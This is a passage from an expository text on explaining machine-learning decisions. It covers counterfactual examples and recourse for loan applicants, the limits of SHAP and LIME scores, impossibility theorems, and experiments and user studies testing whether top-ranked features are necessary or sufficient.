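A provably closest example can still be absurd. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan mention a suggestion to get a higher degree while becoming younger. Wachter and colleagues point out that for images, the closest altered input with a different label is an adversarial example, in which changes too small for a person to notice cause the classifier to make a mistake. Ignatiev and colleagues found something similar with a model that separates real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. Changing a single pixel near the edge of one real 6 was enough to change the prediction, because the fakes sometimes have grey pixels at the edges and the model had learned to rely on them. An engineer debugging the model would want to know this, even though it is useless as advice about how to write a 6.

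Exact methods can exclude unrealistic inputs by adding constraints, such as requiring that an example not be an outlier relative to the training data. As with sufficient sets, someone has to decide which inputs count as realistic. Checking a counterfactual example takes one run of the model, which shows whether the altered input gets the other prediction. Checking that a set of feature values guarantees a prediction is harder, because it requires ruling out exceptions among all the inputs that share those values.

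### Changes that a person can carry out

An applicant who wants recourse needs an action that would turn the refusal into an approval. Applicants can't change some features, such as their age and race. DiCE lets a user choose which features may change and set limits on them, such as a maximum income of 200,000.

Such limits may leave no options, as they do for the first applicant if income can't change. If the features a person can't change include a sufficient set, then by the duality every change set contains at least one of those features, and the person has no recourse.

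Even when a person can control every feature in a change set, acting on a counterfactual example may not produce that example. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that these examples show people where they need to get to but not how to get there. In their illustration, a model grants a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual examples have either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

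But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. The raise in the counterfactual example would then be two and a half times as large as the person needed.

A suggested change can also fail because it alters another feature. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that wants a better rice harvest and gets the suggestion to plant at a higher altitude. Higher fields are colder, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

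Karimi and colleagues prove that making only the changes in a counterfactual example leads, in general, to that example if and only if the changed features have no effects on other features. Otherwise, the person must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. They propose searching instead for the set of actions that takes the least effort, taking all the actions' consequences into account. This requires a causal model of how the features influence each other. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes, one can learn such a model from data by assuming that no hidden factor influences several features at once, but this assumption can be unrealistic.

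Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. They also had a different use in mind: checking a decision for mistakes in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong salary, correcting the record doesn't change the applicant's savings, so it is reasonable to treat the features as independent. That assumption is poor for someone planning what to do over the next year, who also needs the lender to keep the same model in the meantime.

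### Legal requirements for explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in mind. In 2017 they argued that the regulation gave people no binding right to an explanation of a decision, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which has no legal force of its own.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice took a more generous view in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which arose from an automated credit check. The court held that the person concerned can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles by which the system actually used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It added that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual example, but the court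 didn't require one, and a company could presumably choose which of many changes to mention.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes the American credit rules at the time. A lender that refused credit had to send a notice with no more than four specific reasons, and could not leave out any principal reason for the refusal. Neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defined a principal reason. Counterfactual explanations might have met the requirement, but so might many other ways of choosing features. A notice to the first applicant could have listed a low income, no savings and no guarantor. All three are true and relevant, but the applicant could not have learned from the list that a high income and a guarantor would be enough.

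## Why contribution scores do not determine either answer

Contribution scores also leave out how feature values combine. Two models with three yes/no features are enough to prove this if an instance has the same scores under both models but different sufficient sets or change sets.

### Two rules with the same scores

Both models take three binary features. The first predicts 1 if at least two features are 1, and the second predicts 1 if an odd number are 1. The instance is (1,1,1), and the baseline consists of all eight possible inputs, weighted equally. Both models predict 1 for the instance and average 1/2 over the baseline, so in each case SHAP divides a difference of 1/2 among the features.

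SHAP's value function is the share of inputs with prediction 1 when some features keep the instance's values. The features play identical roles, so this share depends only on how many of them stay fixed:

| Features fixed at 1 | At least two | Odd number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

With the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the score of any feature is:

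- At least two: (1/4)/3 + (1/4)/6 + (1/4)/6 + 0/3 = 1/6
- Odd number: 0/3 + 0/6 + 0/6 + (1/2)/3 = 1/6

Both models give the scores (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), but the other two questions have different answers:

| Rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | any two features | any two features |
| Odd number | all three features | each feature alone |

Changing any single feature leaves the prediction unchanged under the first rule but reverses it under the second. The scores, the prediction and the average output are the same for both models, so nobody can tell from them whether a single change would reverse the prediction. This proves the modest claim for SHAP.

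Ordinary approval rules can produce the same SHAP scores but differ in which features are sufficient and which changes would reverse the decision. Suppose three lenders look at income, savings and a guarantor. The first requires all three, the second requires any two, and the third requires any one. An applicant has all three, and the baseline is a single applicant who has none. Each feature scores 1/3 at every lender. But the number of features needed to guarantee approval is three at the first lender, two at the second and one at the third, and the number the applicant would have to lose to be refused is one, two and three, respectively.

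LIME's coefficients can coincide too. Suppose LIME flips each value of (1,1,1) with probability p and uses no regularisation. Under the "at least two" rule, if a feature keeps its value, the prediction stays at 1 unless both others flip, so it stays at 1 with probability 1 − p². If the feature flips, the prediction stays at 1 only if both others keep their values, which has probability (1−p)². The feature's coefficient is the difference, 2p(1−p). Under the odd-number rule, the same calculation gives (1−2p)². When p is about 0.211, all three coefficients under each rule are 1/3.

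The coefficients differ at other widths. They are 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.5, and about 0.10 and 0.81 at p = 0.05. Even at 0.211, LIME's fit scores differ (0.55 and 0.23), so someone who saw both full explanations could tell that the models differ.

With four features, two models can have the same LIME scores at every kernel width but different sufficient feature values. Suppose one lender approves applicants who have both a high income and savings, or both a guarantor and a house. Another approves those who have both a high income and a guarantor, or both savings and a house. For an applicant who has all four, a high income and savings guarantee approval from the first lender but not from the second.

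Within each rule, the four features have interchangeable roles, so any method whose scores don't depend on feature names must give them equal scores. The second rule is the first with savings and the guarantor swapped, so the score must also be the same under both rules. With all 16 inputs equally likely, every SHAP score is 9/64. LIME's coefficients and fit scores are also the same under both rules at every p. The same argument applies to any method that gives each feature one number, as long as the method and the baseline treat the features alike.

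### What a whole family of scores would miss

SHAP belongs to a family called semivalues, which average what a feature adds to sets of other features, using weights that depend only on the size of the set. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights all sets equally. It distinguishes the first two rules above, giving each feature 3/16 under "at least two" and 1/8 under "odd number". If LIME flips features independently and fits its model without regularisation, its coefficients are also semivalues, of a game in which missing features take their flipped values.

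Even all the semivalues together do not determine either answer. Fried (2026) shows in *What Semivalues Cannot See* that they reveal only each feature's total synergy at each set size. The synergy of a set is the part of its worth that its smaller subsets don't account for.

Compared with an applicant who has nothing, the first four-feature lender has one unit of synergy between income and savings and one between the guarantor and the house. The second lender pairs the features differently, but each feature still shares one unit of synergy with one other feature. The difference between the two games is Fried's example of a game that every semivalue scores as zero.

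With three features, the whole family of scores determines the game. With four, it provides 13 of the 15 independent numbers needed. With ten, it provides 91 of 1,023, and SHAP alone provides ten. Adding interaction scores for pairs of features is enough to recover the game when there are four features. When there are ten, it raises the total only to 336, and recovering the whole game requires interaction scores for groups of up to five features.

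In the classical problems where economists use the Shapley value, such as sharing airport landing fees, semivalues capture between 90% and 100% of the game by Fried's measure, compared with about 9% for a random game. Fried also compared all 7,579 voting rules for five players in which extra support never hurts. Some rules with different structures had identical semivalues, but none of these were points systems with a pass mark. So someone who knows that a model is a points system might be able to reconstruct it from the whole family of semivalues. SHAP scores alone wouldn't be enough, because the three lenders who require one, two or three good qualities all use points systems and have the same SHAP scores.

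*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) makes a similar defence for data selection, where the players are training examples. It gives an infinite family of three-player games in which every player's Shapley value is zero, but argues that the games produced by machine learning can't take arbitrary values, so their structure might make the scores informative. This is a reasonable hope, but it needs evidence about real models.

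### An impossibility theorem

The small examples leave open whether scores usually help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much broader result for continuous features. They treat a question about a model as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's output. The null hypothesis is that the model rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative is that it falls. The user sees only the scores and must choose, perhaps with the help of a coin. Two quantities describe how well the user does:

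- Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the null hypothesis, that the user accepts it.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the alternative, that the user rejects the null hypothesis.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. One who always rejects gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. In general, ignoring the scores gives a specificity of exactly 1 minus the sensitivity. The theorem is that a user of any complete and linear method can't do better:

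specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Completeness is another name for SHAP's efficiency condition. "Linear" here means only that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the score its own function would get alone. SHAP with marginal filling-in satisfies both conditions. Integrated gradients, a method common for neural networks, also satisfies them under some smoothness conditions. It follows a straight line from a baseline input to the instance and adds up the model's slope in each feature along the way.

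The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, with room to vary around the instance, and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single suitable example is enough. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the instance with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

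The proof relies on the baseline. If a model depends on one feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal the prediction minus the average output. One can therefore set the score to any number by changing the model far from the instance. Suppose baseline incomes are spread evenly from £20,000 to £60,000 and the applicant earns £30,000. Both of these models give the applicant 0 points:

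| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 to £25,000 | −5 points | 5 points |
| £25,000 to £35,000 | rises 1 point per £1,000 | falls 1 point per £1,000 |
| £35,000 to £60,000 | falls 1.6 points per £1,000 | falls 0.96 points per £1,000 |
| Average output | −10 | −10 |
| SHAP score of income | 10 | 10 |

An extra £1,000 of income gains the applicant a point under model A and loses one under model B, but income's contribution score is 10 under both. Adding terms that depend only on other features would not change that score, because the method is linear.

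Suppose a user who sees these scores rejects the null hypothesis with probability h. Rejecting it is wrong under model A and right under model B, so specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h. Their sum therefore can't exceed 1. The same construction works for any two behaviours near the instance.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In recourse, the user wants to know whether to increase or decrease a feature. In the search for spurious features, the user wants to know whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray. A complete and linear method cannot guarantee better results than guessing in either task.

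They also criticise a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem for continuous features doesn't cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The inference is still unsafe, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

The plain gradient, the model's slope at the instance, can reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but SHAP can't, even though it uses far more information about the model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) helps to explain why by proving that completeness conflicts with a local rule under which a feature scores zero if small changes to it have no effect. If a model is flat around the instance but has a different output at the baseline, the local rule requires every score to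 be zero, while completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs.

### Does it happen with ordinary models?

A theorem about the worst model in a class may say little about typical ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, at the instance x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the score has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. (The proof also needs the baseline average of x to be zero, a condition missing from the formal statement.)

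For example, take n = 2 and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. The score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. With a = 1, the output rises with x at the instance, but the score is −0.64. The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens with probability 31%.

They then tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone age) and three standard image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained predictions for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. For the recourse task, the user recommended increasing a feature if its score was above a threshold. For the spurious-feature task, only the size of the score counted. They repeated each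 test with 40 thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME, which are more local methods, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. These tests ran LIME with continuous inputs drawn near the instance instead of the package's default bins, so its success may not carry over to the default settings.

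The recourse results probably make SHAP scores look less informative than they are. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative SHAP score for anyone whose value is below average. A user who took a positive score as advice to increase the feature would therefore often be wrong, but one who also knew the feature's value and average could calculate the coefficient exactly.

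This may also be why integrated gradients tended to do better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was zero, the feature's average after rescaling. Hardly any instance is below the minimum, so the sign of the score is less misleading. But the objection doesn't affect the spurious-feature results, which didn't depend on the sign, or the theorem, which covers any decision rule the user might apply.

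### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, other model classes too simple to contain the construction, or yes/no features. It also doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients aren't complete, or SHAP with conditional filling-in, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there. The small examples with yes/no features fill some of these gaps. They cover LIME, and they also cover conditional SHAP when the features are independent, because both ways of filling in missing features then agree.

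A sensible lender might rule out model A, which penalises high earners, and allow only models whose output never falls as income rises. The user would then know the direction without any scores, but still couldn't tell from them whether a small raise would help. With the same applicant and baseline as before, two such models both give income a score of −7.5. The first is flat from £25,000 to £35,000 and rises by 1 point per £1,000 elsewhere. The second is flat up to £25,000, rises by 1 point per £1,000 up to £35,000, and rises by 0.64 points per £1,000 after that. A £1,000 raise changes nothing under the first model and adds 1 point under the second.

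The theorem limits what a user can learn from any method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misreads it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are wrong. In the example above, income's score of 10 correctly describes how far the applicant's output is above the average under both models.

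Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to linearity in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. A linear method gives every player a score of zero in many games, and adding any of these games to a model leaves its scores unchanged. They found two four-player games in which adding players in the order of their Shapley ranking gives the highest possible total worth of the groups formed along the way. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking gives the lowest possible total. Their alternative methods drop linearity and fit the closest additive approximation to the game. These methods may produce better rankings, but they can't distinguish the two four-feature lenders because they also give interchangeable features equal scores.

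In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how simple a model must be for an explanation to be informative. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it are, as a class, less able to fit random labels than the models consistent with the prediction alone.

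For d features, SHAP gives d equations about 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep tree can fit any sample of points using tiny regions that don't affect the scores. They become informative if the depth is limited and there are enough sample points. But the proof of this second result uses only the fact that the scores reveal the model's average output, and knowing that average is of little use to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

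This criticism also applies to some counterfactual examples. An example that a program finds by local search is uninformative for rich classes of models, but a provably closest example is informative because the prediction must stay the same at all smaller distances. Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are unsuitable for auditing and regulation unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability.

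Their standard seems too strict for recourse. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would get them approved has a correct answer to a practical question, even if almost any model could have produced it.

### Recourse and robustness

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that giving applicants advice that works can be incompatible with giving nearly identical applicants nearly identical advice, which seems fair. The result covers any method that gives one number per feature, including LIME.

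A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable input would satisfy the user, its scores give a direction towards such an input. The size of the scores doesn't matter. A method is robust if its scores change continuously with the instance. For practically any way of measuring what users want, there is a continuous model for which no method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

A continuous contribution score can fail to show users which way to change a feature, even for a model as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose users want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right works if x is at least −0.75, and moving left works if x is at most 0.75. For the score's sign to give a direction that works, the score must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. A continuous score must then equal zero somewhere between those points, where it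 gives no direction even though the user could reach the goal. SmoothGrad, for example, gives 2x, which fails at x = 0.

Counterfactual examples always provide recourse when it exists, so they cannot always vary continuously with the input. For example, if a model refuses everyone inside a circle, the shortest way out is directly away from the centre. Two people close to the centre but on opposite sides of it therefore get opposite advice, and both are advised correctly.

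Fokkema and colleagues also describe a program that rejects photos with too little contrast between the person and the background. One rejected photo would have been accepted with a darker background, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that didn't separate the person from the background.

The conflict disappears if the inputs the user wants to reach form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The nearest point in the region is then unique and moves continuously with the instance. Linear classifiers have such regions, but few complicated ones do. When recourse and robustness conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first, which seems right for a refused applicant. They also suggest reporting a set of options, much as DiCE does.

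*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines whether feature rankings stay stable when developers retrain a model. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. Retraining with a new random seed changed the top SHAP feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. An applicant could therefore get a different "most important" reason after retraining, even if their circumstances hadn't changed.

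### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that would answer it. For example, to find out whether the output responds to some features, one can sample their values at random and check whether the output changes noticeably. If the output doesn't depend on those features, the test will never find a change. It can miss a change that occurs only in a small region, but a limit on how steeply the output can vary keeps that region from being too small.

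Suppose the output can't change faster than the features do, the features can vary by 5%, and a change of 1% in the output matters. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect such a change more than 90% of the time. Their formula gives five evaluations for one feature, about 22,000 for ten, and about 210 million for 20.

The formula underestimates the number of model queries needed if the largest change occurs at a corner of the range, where only a small part of the surrounding region can be sampled. With ten features, the number needed could be about 1,000 times higher. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method that only queries the model needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

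Narrow questions can still take few evaluations to answer. For 20 yes/no features, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs, so 210 evaluations are enough to find every way of reversing a prediction with at most two changes. For the lender's first applicant, six evaluations find both minimal change sets. Guarantees take many more, since confirming by queries alone that one of 20 yes/no values guarantees a prediction means checking all 524,288 combinations of the others.

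## What experiments show about top-ranked features

One can also test the scores by running the model directly. If SHAP ranks a feature first for some applicant, one can change only that feature and see whether the prediction changes, or hold it fixed while varying the others and see whether the prediction stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that SHAP does about as well as guessing on recourse, asked about the direction of small changes to a feature. Other researchers have asked whether holding the top-ranked features fixed is enough to keep the prediction the same, or whether changing them is enough to reverse it.

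### Changing or holding one feature at a time

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues ran such a test on three datasets: Adult-Income, where the model predicts whether somebody earns over $50,000, and two sets of loans, LendingClub and German-Credit. The first two have 8 features and German-Credit has 20. For 200 test inputs from each dataset, they ranked the features with LIME and SHAP. They then asked two programs, DiCE and their own version of Wachter and colleagues' method, for between one and eight different counterfactual examples, and restricted which features the programs could change. This gave them two measures:

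- Necessity is the share of the requested examples that a program finds when it can change only the feature in question.
- Sufficiency is how far that share falls, compared with an unrestricted search, when the program has to leave the feature alone but can change all the others.

If we request one example for the lender's first applicant, income has a necessity of 0% because no single change brings approval. Its sufficiency is 100% because nothing brings approval while income stays low. For the second applicant, income scores 100% on both measures.

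On German-Credit, the necessity of each of the three top-ranked features was at most 50%, and often below 30%. When the programs could instead change every feature outside the top three, they found nearly all the examples. The pattern was similar but weaker on Adult-Income. Sufficiency was close to zero on both datasets, because the programs could almost always find another way to change the prediction when a top feature was held fixed.

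LendingClub has one dominant feature, a loan grade with seven levels that the company assigns to each borrower. LIME ranked it first for 98% of the test inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual example. Even with this dominant feature, sufficiency stayed below 20% when DiCE was used to search for counterfactuals. It was higher with the other program, but that program often failed to find several different examples, and this measure counts a failed search as evidence of sufficiency.

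### How much of this is the fault of the scores

The necessity results make LIME and SHAP look worse than they are, because they compare one feature with many. Suppose a points system gives three points for one feature and one point for each of 19 others, and an applicant with all 22 points would have to lose six to be refused. Any sensible method would rank the three-point feature first. Changing that feature alone wouldn't cause a refusal, and neither would changing the top three, which are worth five points together. The other 17 features are worth 17 points, so a program that can change all of them can easily cause a refusal. The top features therefore get a necessity of 0% and the rest get 100%, even though the ranking is right.

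Requiring the examples to differ from one another also lowers the necessity scores. A loan grade with seven levels has only six alternatives, so if the program has to find eight examples by changing the grade alone, necessity can't exceed 75%. For a yes/no feature, the limit is 12.5%. This probably explains part of why the grade's necessity fell as the number of requested examples rose.

Comparing single features is fairer, and the results mostly support the LIME and SHAP rankings. Higher-ranked features usually had higher necessity, meaning that changing one of them alone was more likely to change the prediction. The exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education.

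The sufficiency results are harder to dismiss, because every counterfactual example found with a feature held fixed proves that the feature's value doesn't guarantee the prediction over the whole feature space. Holding all of the top three features fixed gave similarly low sufficiency scores. But this test of sufficiency is strict. A feature value could preserve the prediction for 95% of inputs and still get a sufficiency of zero, because the programs search for exceptions and don't measure how common they are.

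SHAP also ran with an unusual baseline, a single input made of each feature's median value. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues chose it for speed and acknowledge that it may have limited SHAP's performance. One of their examples shows how much the baseline can matter. A model predicts 1 if 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the instance is (1,1). With the median baseline, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. With the training data as the baseline, the scores are 0.69 and 0.28. Lowering x₂ alone to 0.49 would change the prediction, so its score of 0 doesn't mean that x₂ is irrelevant.

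### Three accounts of one hospital model

The same researchers then studied a neural network that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient who arrives at the emergency department. The network uses 222 features: 13 triage measurements, 9 demographic facts and 200 yes/no features for the patient's complaints. They added a third ranking, which scores each feature by how often DiCE changes it when generating counterfactual examples.

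On the hospital data, DiCE tended to rank the triage measurements highest, LIME ranked the complaints highest, and SHAP ranked the demographic facts highest. LIME and SHAP scores had almost no correlation on this data. On the two datasets with eight features, the two methods had given closely matching results for which features mattered on average.

An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the model relied mainly on medical complaints, while one who used SHAP or DiCE would ask about demographics. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues point out that demographic facts may be legitimate signals in health care, so neither account shows that the model is unfair.

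Some of the disagreement may come from the settings. If SHAP used the median baseline here too, the baseline omits any complaint that fewer than half of patients have. Every patient without that complaint then gets a score of exactly zero for it, even if its absence affected the prediction. SHAP did give scores near zero to many complaints. When features tied, the researchers gave them all the worst rank in the tie, which would have pushed those complaints further down SHAP's list.

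Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactual examples as changing its first or second. For about 26% of the patients, that third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, a rating the triage nurse assigns, so LIME ranked it below two features that seem to affect the prediction less. With SHAP, changing a higher-ranked feature was more likely to change the prediction than changing a lower-ranked one.

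On German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often for 98% of the test inputs ranked 13th and 18th on average under LIME. But DiCE's objective rewards varied examples, so it tends to spread its changes over many features. Changing a feature that DiCE often changes is one of many possible ways to get a different prediction, and not necessarily the best, so DiCE's ranking shouldn't be treated as the correct answer when judging LIME and SHAP.

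### The top few features against the best set

Watson and colleagues tested whether SHAP's top-ranked features together explain a prediction. For each size k from one to nine, they compared SHAP's top k features with the best set of k features that LENS could find, measuring the probability of sufficiency with each set fixed. The LENS sets had a higher probability on both 50 inputs from a German credit dataset and 25 emails from a spam filter.

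LENS was almost certain to do at least as well as SHAP in this comparison, because it tests every set of size k, including the one SHAP picks, and keeps the set that scores best on the measure used to compare them. The result shows that taking the top k features from a SHAP list often fails to give the most sufficient set, but not that LENS is a better method in general.

SHAP ranks features individually, but the best pair depends on which features work together. For example, a lender might approve applicants who have both a high income and savings, or both a guarantor and a house. An applicant with all four gets four equal SHAP scores, so the "top two" could be any of six pairs. Two of these pairs guarantee approval. The other four, such as income and a guarantor, lead to approval for only three quarters of the possible values of the remaining features. A pair picked at random therefore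 leads to approval for 5/6 of those values on average, while LENS finds a pair that guarantees it.

The two methods can agree for simpler rules. With the original lender, SHAP's top feature guarantees the first applicant's refusal, and its top two guarantee the third applicant's approval, whichever way one breaks the tie for second place.

### Newer versions of the test

In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to oil and gas exploration, where a model predicts whether drilling at a site will find hydrocarbons. They found that counterfactual searches work poorly with many features and little data, so they altered feature values directly. For necessity, they varied one feature of a site and counted how often the prediction changed. For sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from a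 reference site into sites with the opposite prediction, and counted how many switched to the reference site's prediction. This improves on the 2021 design, in which a failed search could be counted as evidence of sufficiency.

One experiment used LIME and SHAP to explain 101 test cases under four models and checked whether necessity and sufficiency fell from each rank to the next. Under two of the models, naive Bayes and a voting classifier, the second-ranked features were more necessary than the first-ranked ones for both LIME and SHAP. However, SHAP's ranking broadly matched the order of sufficiency under all four models, which is roughly what one would expect from the link between SHAP and sufficiency that Watson and colleagues proved.

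The two failures on necessity nearly amount to one, because naive Bayes has five of the voting classifier's seven votes. The method of scoring ranks is also weak, because Chowdhury and colleagues computed one overall necessity score per feature and averaged the scores of whichever features appeared at each rank. They never tested whether a feature was necessary for the particular site where LIME or SHAP ranked it first. Under naive Bayes, a single feature came first in 71 of the 101 SHAP explanations, so the first-place average is mostly that feature's overall score.

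The same questions apply to rankings that don't come from LIME or SHAP. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to make a decision and name the three features that influenced it most. In one task, the models matched 100 invented clients, each with 18 features, to financial advisors, and in the other they rated the risk of 100 prompts, each containing three or four risky passages. The researchers then changed one feature at a time to measure necessity, and removed the other changeable features while keeping that one to measure sufficiency.

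The order in which the models listed their three features correlated modestly with both necessity and sufficiency. The correlation was about 0.35 for both measures in the advisor task, and 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency in the risk task. In about 58% of the advisor decisions, by either measure, at least one feature that the model left out scored higher than the weakest feature it named. In the risk task, this happened in 26% of decisions for necessity and 9% for sufficiency.

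The 58% figure compares the highest-scoring of 15 omitted features with the lowest-scoring of the three named ones. Each feature's score comes from only three trials, so some omitted feature would often win by luck. On average, the three named features were about as necessary as the three strongest omitted ones (0.58 against 0.56), a respectable result given that the researchers picked the omitted ones for their high scores.

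Necessity and sufficiency measures often rank features differently. In the advisor task, the correlation between the two orders of the named features was only 0.18 to 0.35 across the eight models, so no single ranking, from any method, could have matched both well.

Later studies have improved the measurements without overturning the 2021 results. A feature's rank gives some information about both sufficiency and counterfactual change, and more about sufficiency in SHAP's case. But a top rank is not good evidence that the feature's value guarantees the prediction, or that changing that value would be enough to change the prediction.

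### What people do with the explanations

A score that doesn't logically determine an answer could still help a person guess it, so researchers also test explanations on people. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that many papers propose ways to generate counterfactual examples, but only a few check whether people understand them.

Experiments commonly use two tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person alters an input to get a different output. The review *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports that early results conflict. In the original Anchors study of 2018, rules made people's predictions more precise and less effortful in some forward tasks. A broader study later found that LIME helped people predict outputs more than rules did, and that neither had a clear advantage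 in counterfactual tasks. Results from another study favoured weights when people edited text to change a prediction, and those from a large comparison favoured decision trees over logistic regression.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 340 people recruited online. Participants saw either the weights of a linear formula, a small decision tree, or a mixture of the two. Each explanation approximated a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Each participant did 40 forward trials and 40 counterfactual trials, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others.

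The better format depended on the data. With the explanation visible, people predicted the mushroom model's output correctly 79% of the time using rules and 66% using weights, where guessing would give 50%. For wine, weights did better once the explanation was hidden, by 72% to 64%. People given rules did much worse when they had to remember them, while people given weights did about equally well either way. They may have learned the weights, or seeing the weights may not have helped.

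Changing the prediction was much harder. Participants had to pick one attribute and change its value as little as possible. For wine, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. For mushrooms, the success rates did not differ significantly. One reason the task was hard is that both explanations only approximated the network. A participant could move an attribute past the decision tree's threshold without crossing the network's own boundary. Simulations by Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that people would have succeeded more often by overshooting the threshold.

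This result doesn't show that SHAP is better than rules for recourse. The participants saw one formula that applied to every input, with the multiplier for each attribute, so they could work out roughly how much to change each one. A SHAP score alone doesn't give the multiplier. The researchers also excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, whereas a bank can't exclude customers who misunderstand its letters.

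*Beyond Attribution* (2024) reports a test on images that is closer to the three questions about a refusal. Participants saw an explanation of one prediction and then judged whether the model would give new images the same label or a different one. Those who saw sufficient conditions were 8.1% more precise than those who saw attribution scores for parts of the image, and those who saw counterfactual explanations were 14.2% more precise. Both groups also gave an answer slightly more often. The theory predicts this result, since each group received an explanation designed for its task. But the researchers were testing their own method against someone else's, so the form of the explanation may not be the only cause of the gain.

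People can also infer more from an explanation than it supports. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease. For each one, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open. One open statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The bar chart shown with it gave only each feature's overall importance to the model, not the direction of its effect.

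Feature importance was one of the two formats people understood best, but also one of the two from which they drew the most unsupported conclusions. People who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident. Counterfactual explanations were harder to understand but less likely to be over-read in this way. Some of the errors may have come from general knowledge, since many people know that a high body mass index is linked to diabetes and would call a statement saying so true without looking at the chart. This somewhat weakens the evidence against importance charts, but loan applicants also have beliefs about what lenders want and might make similar errors.

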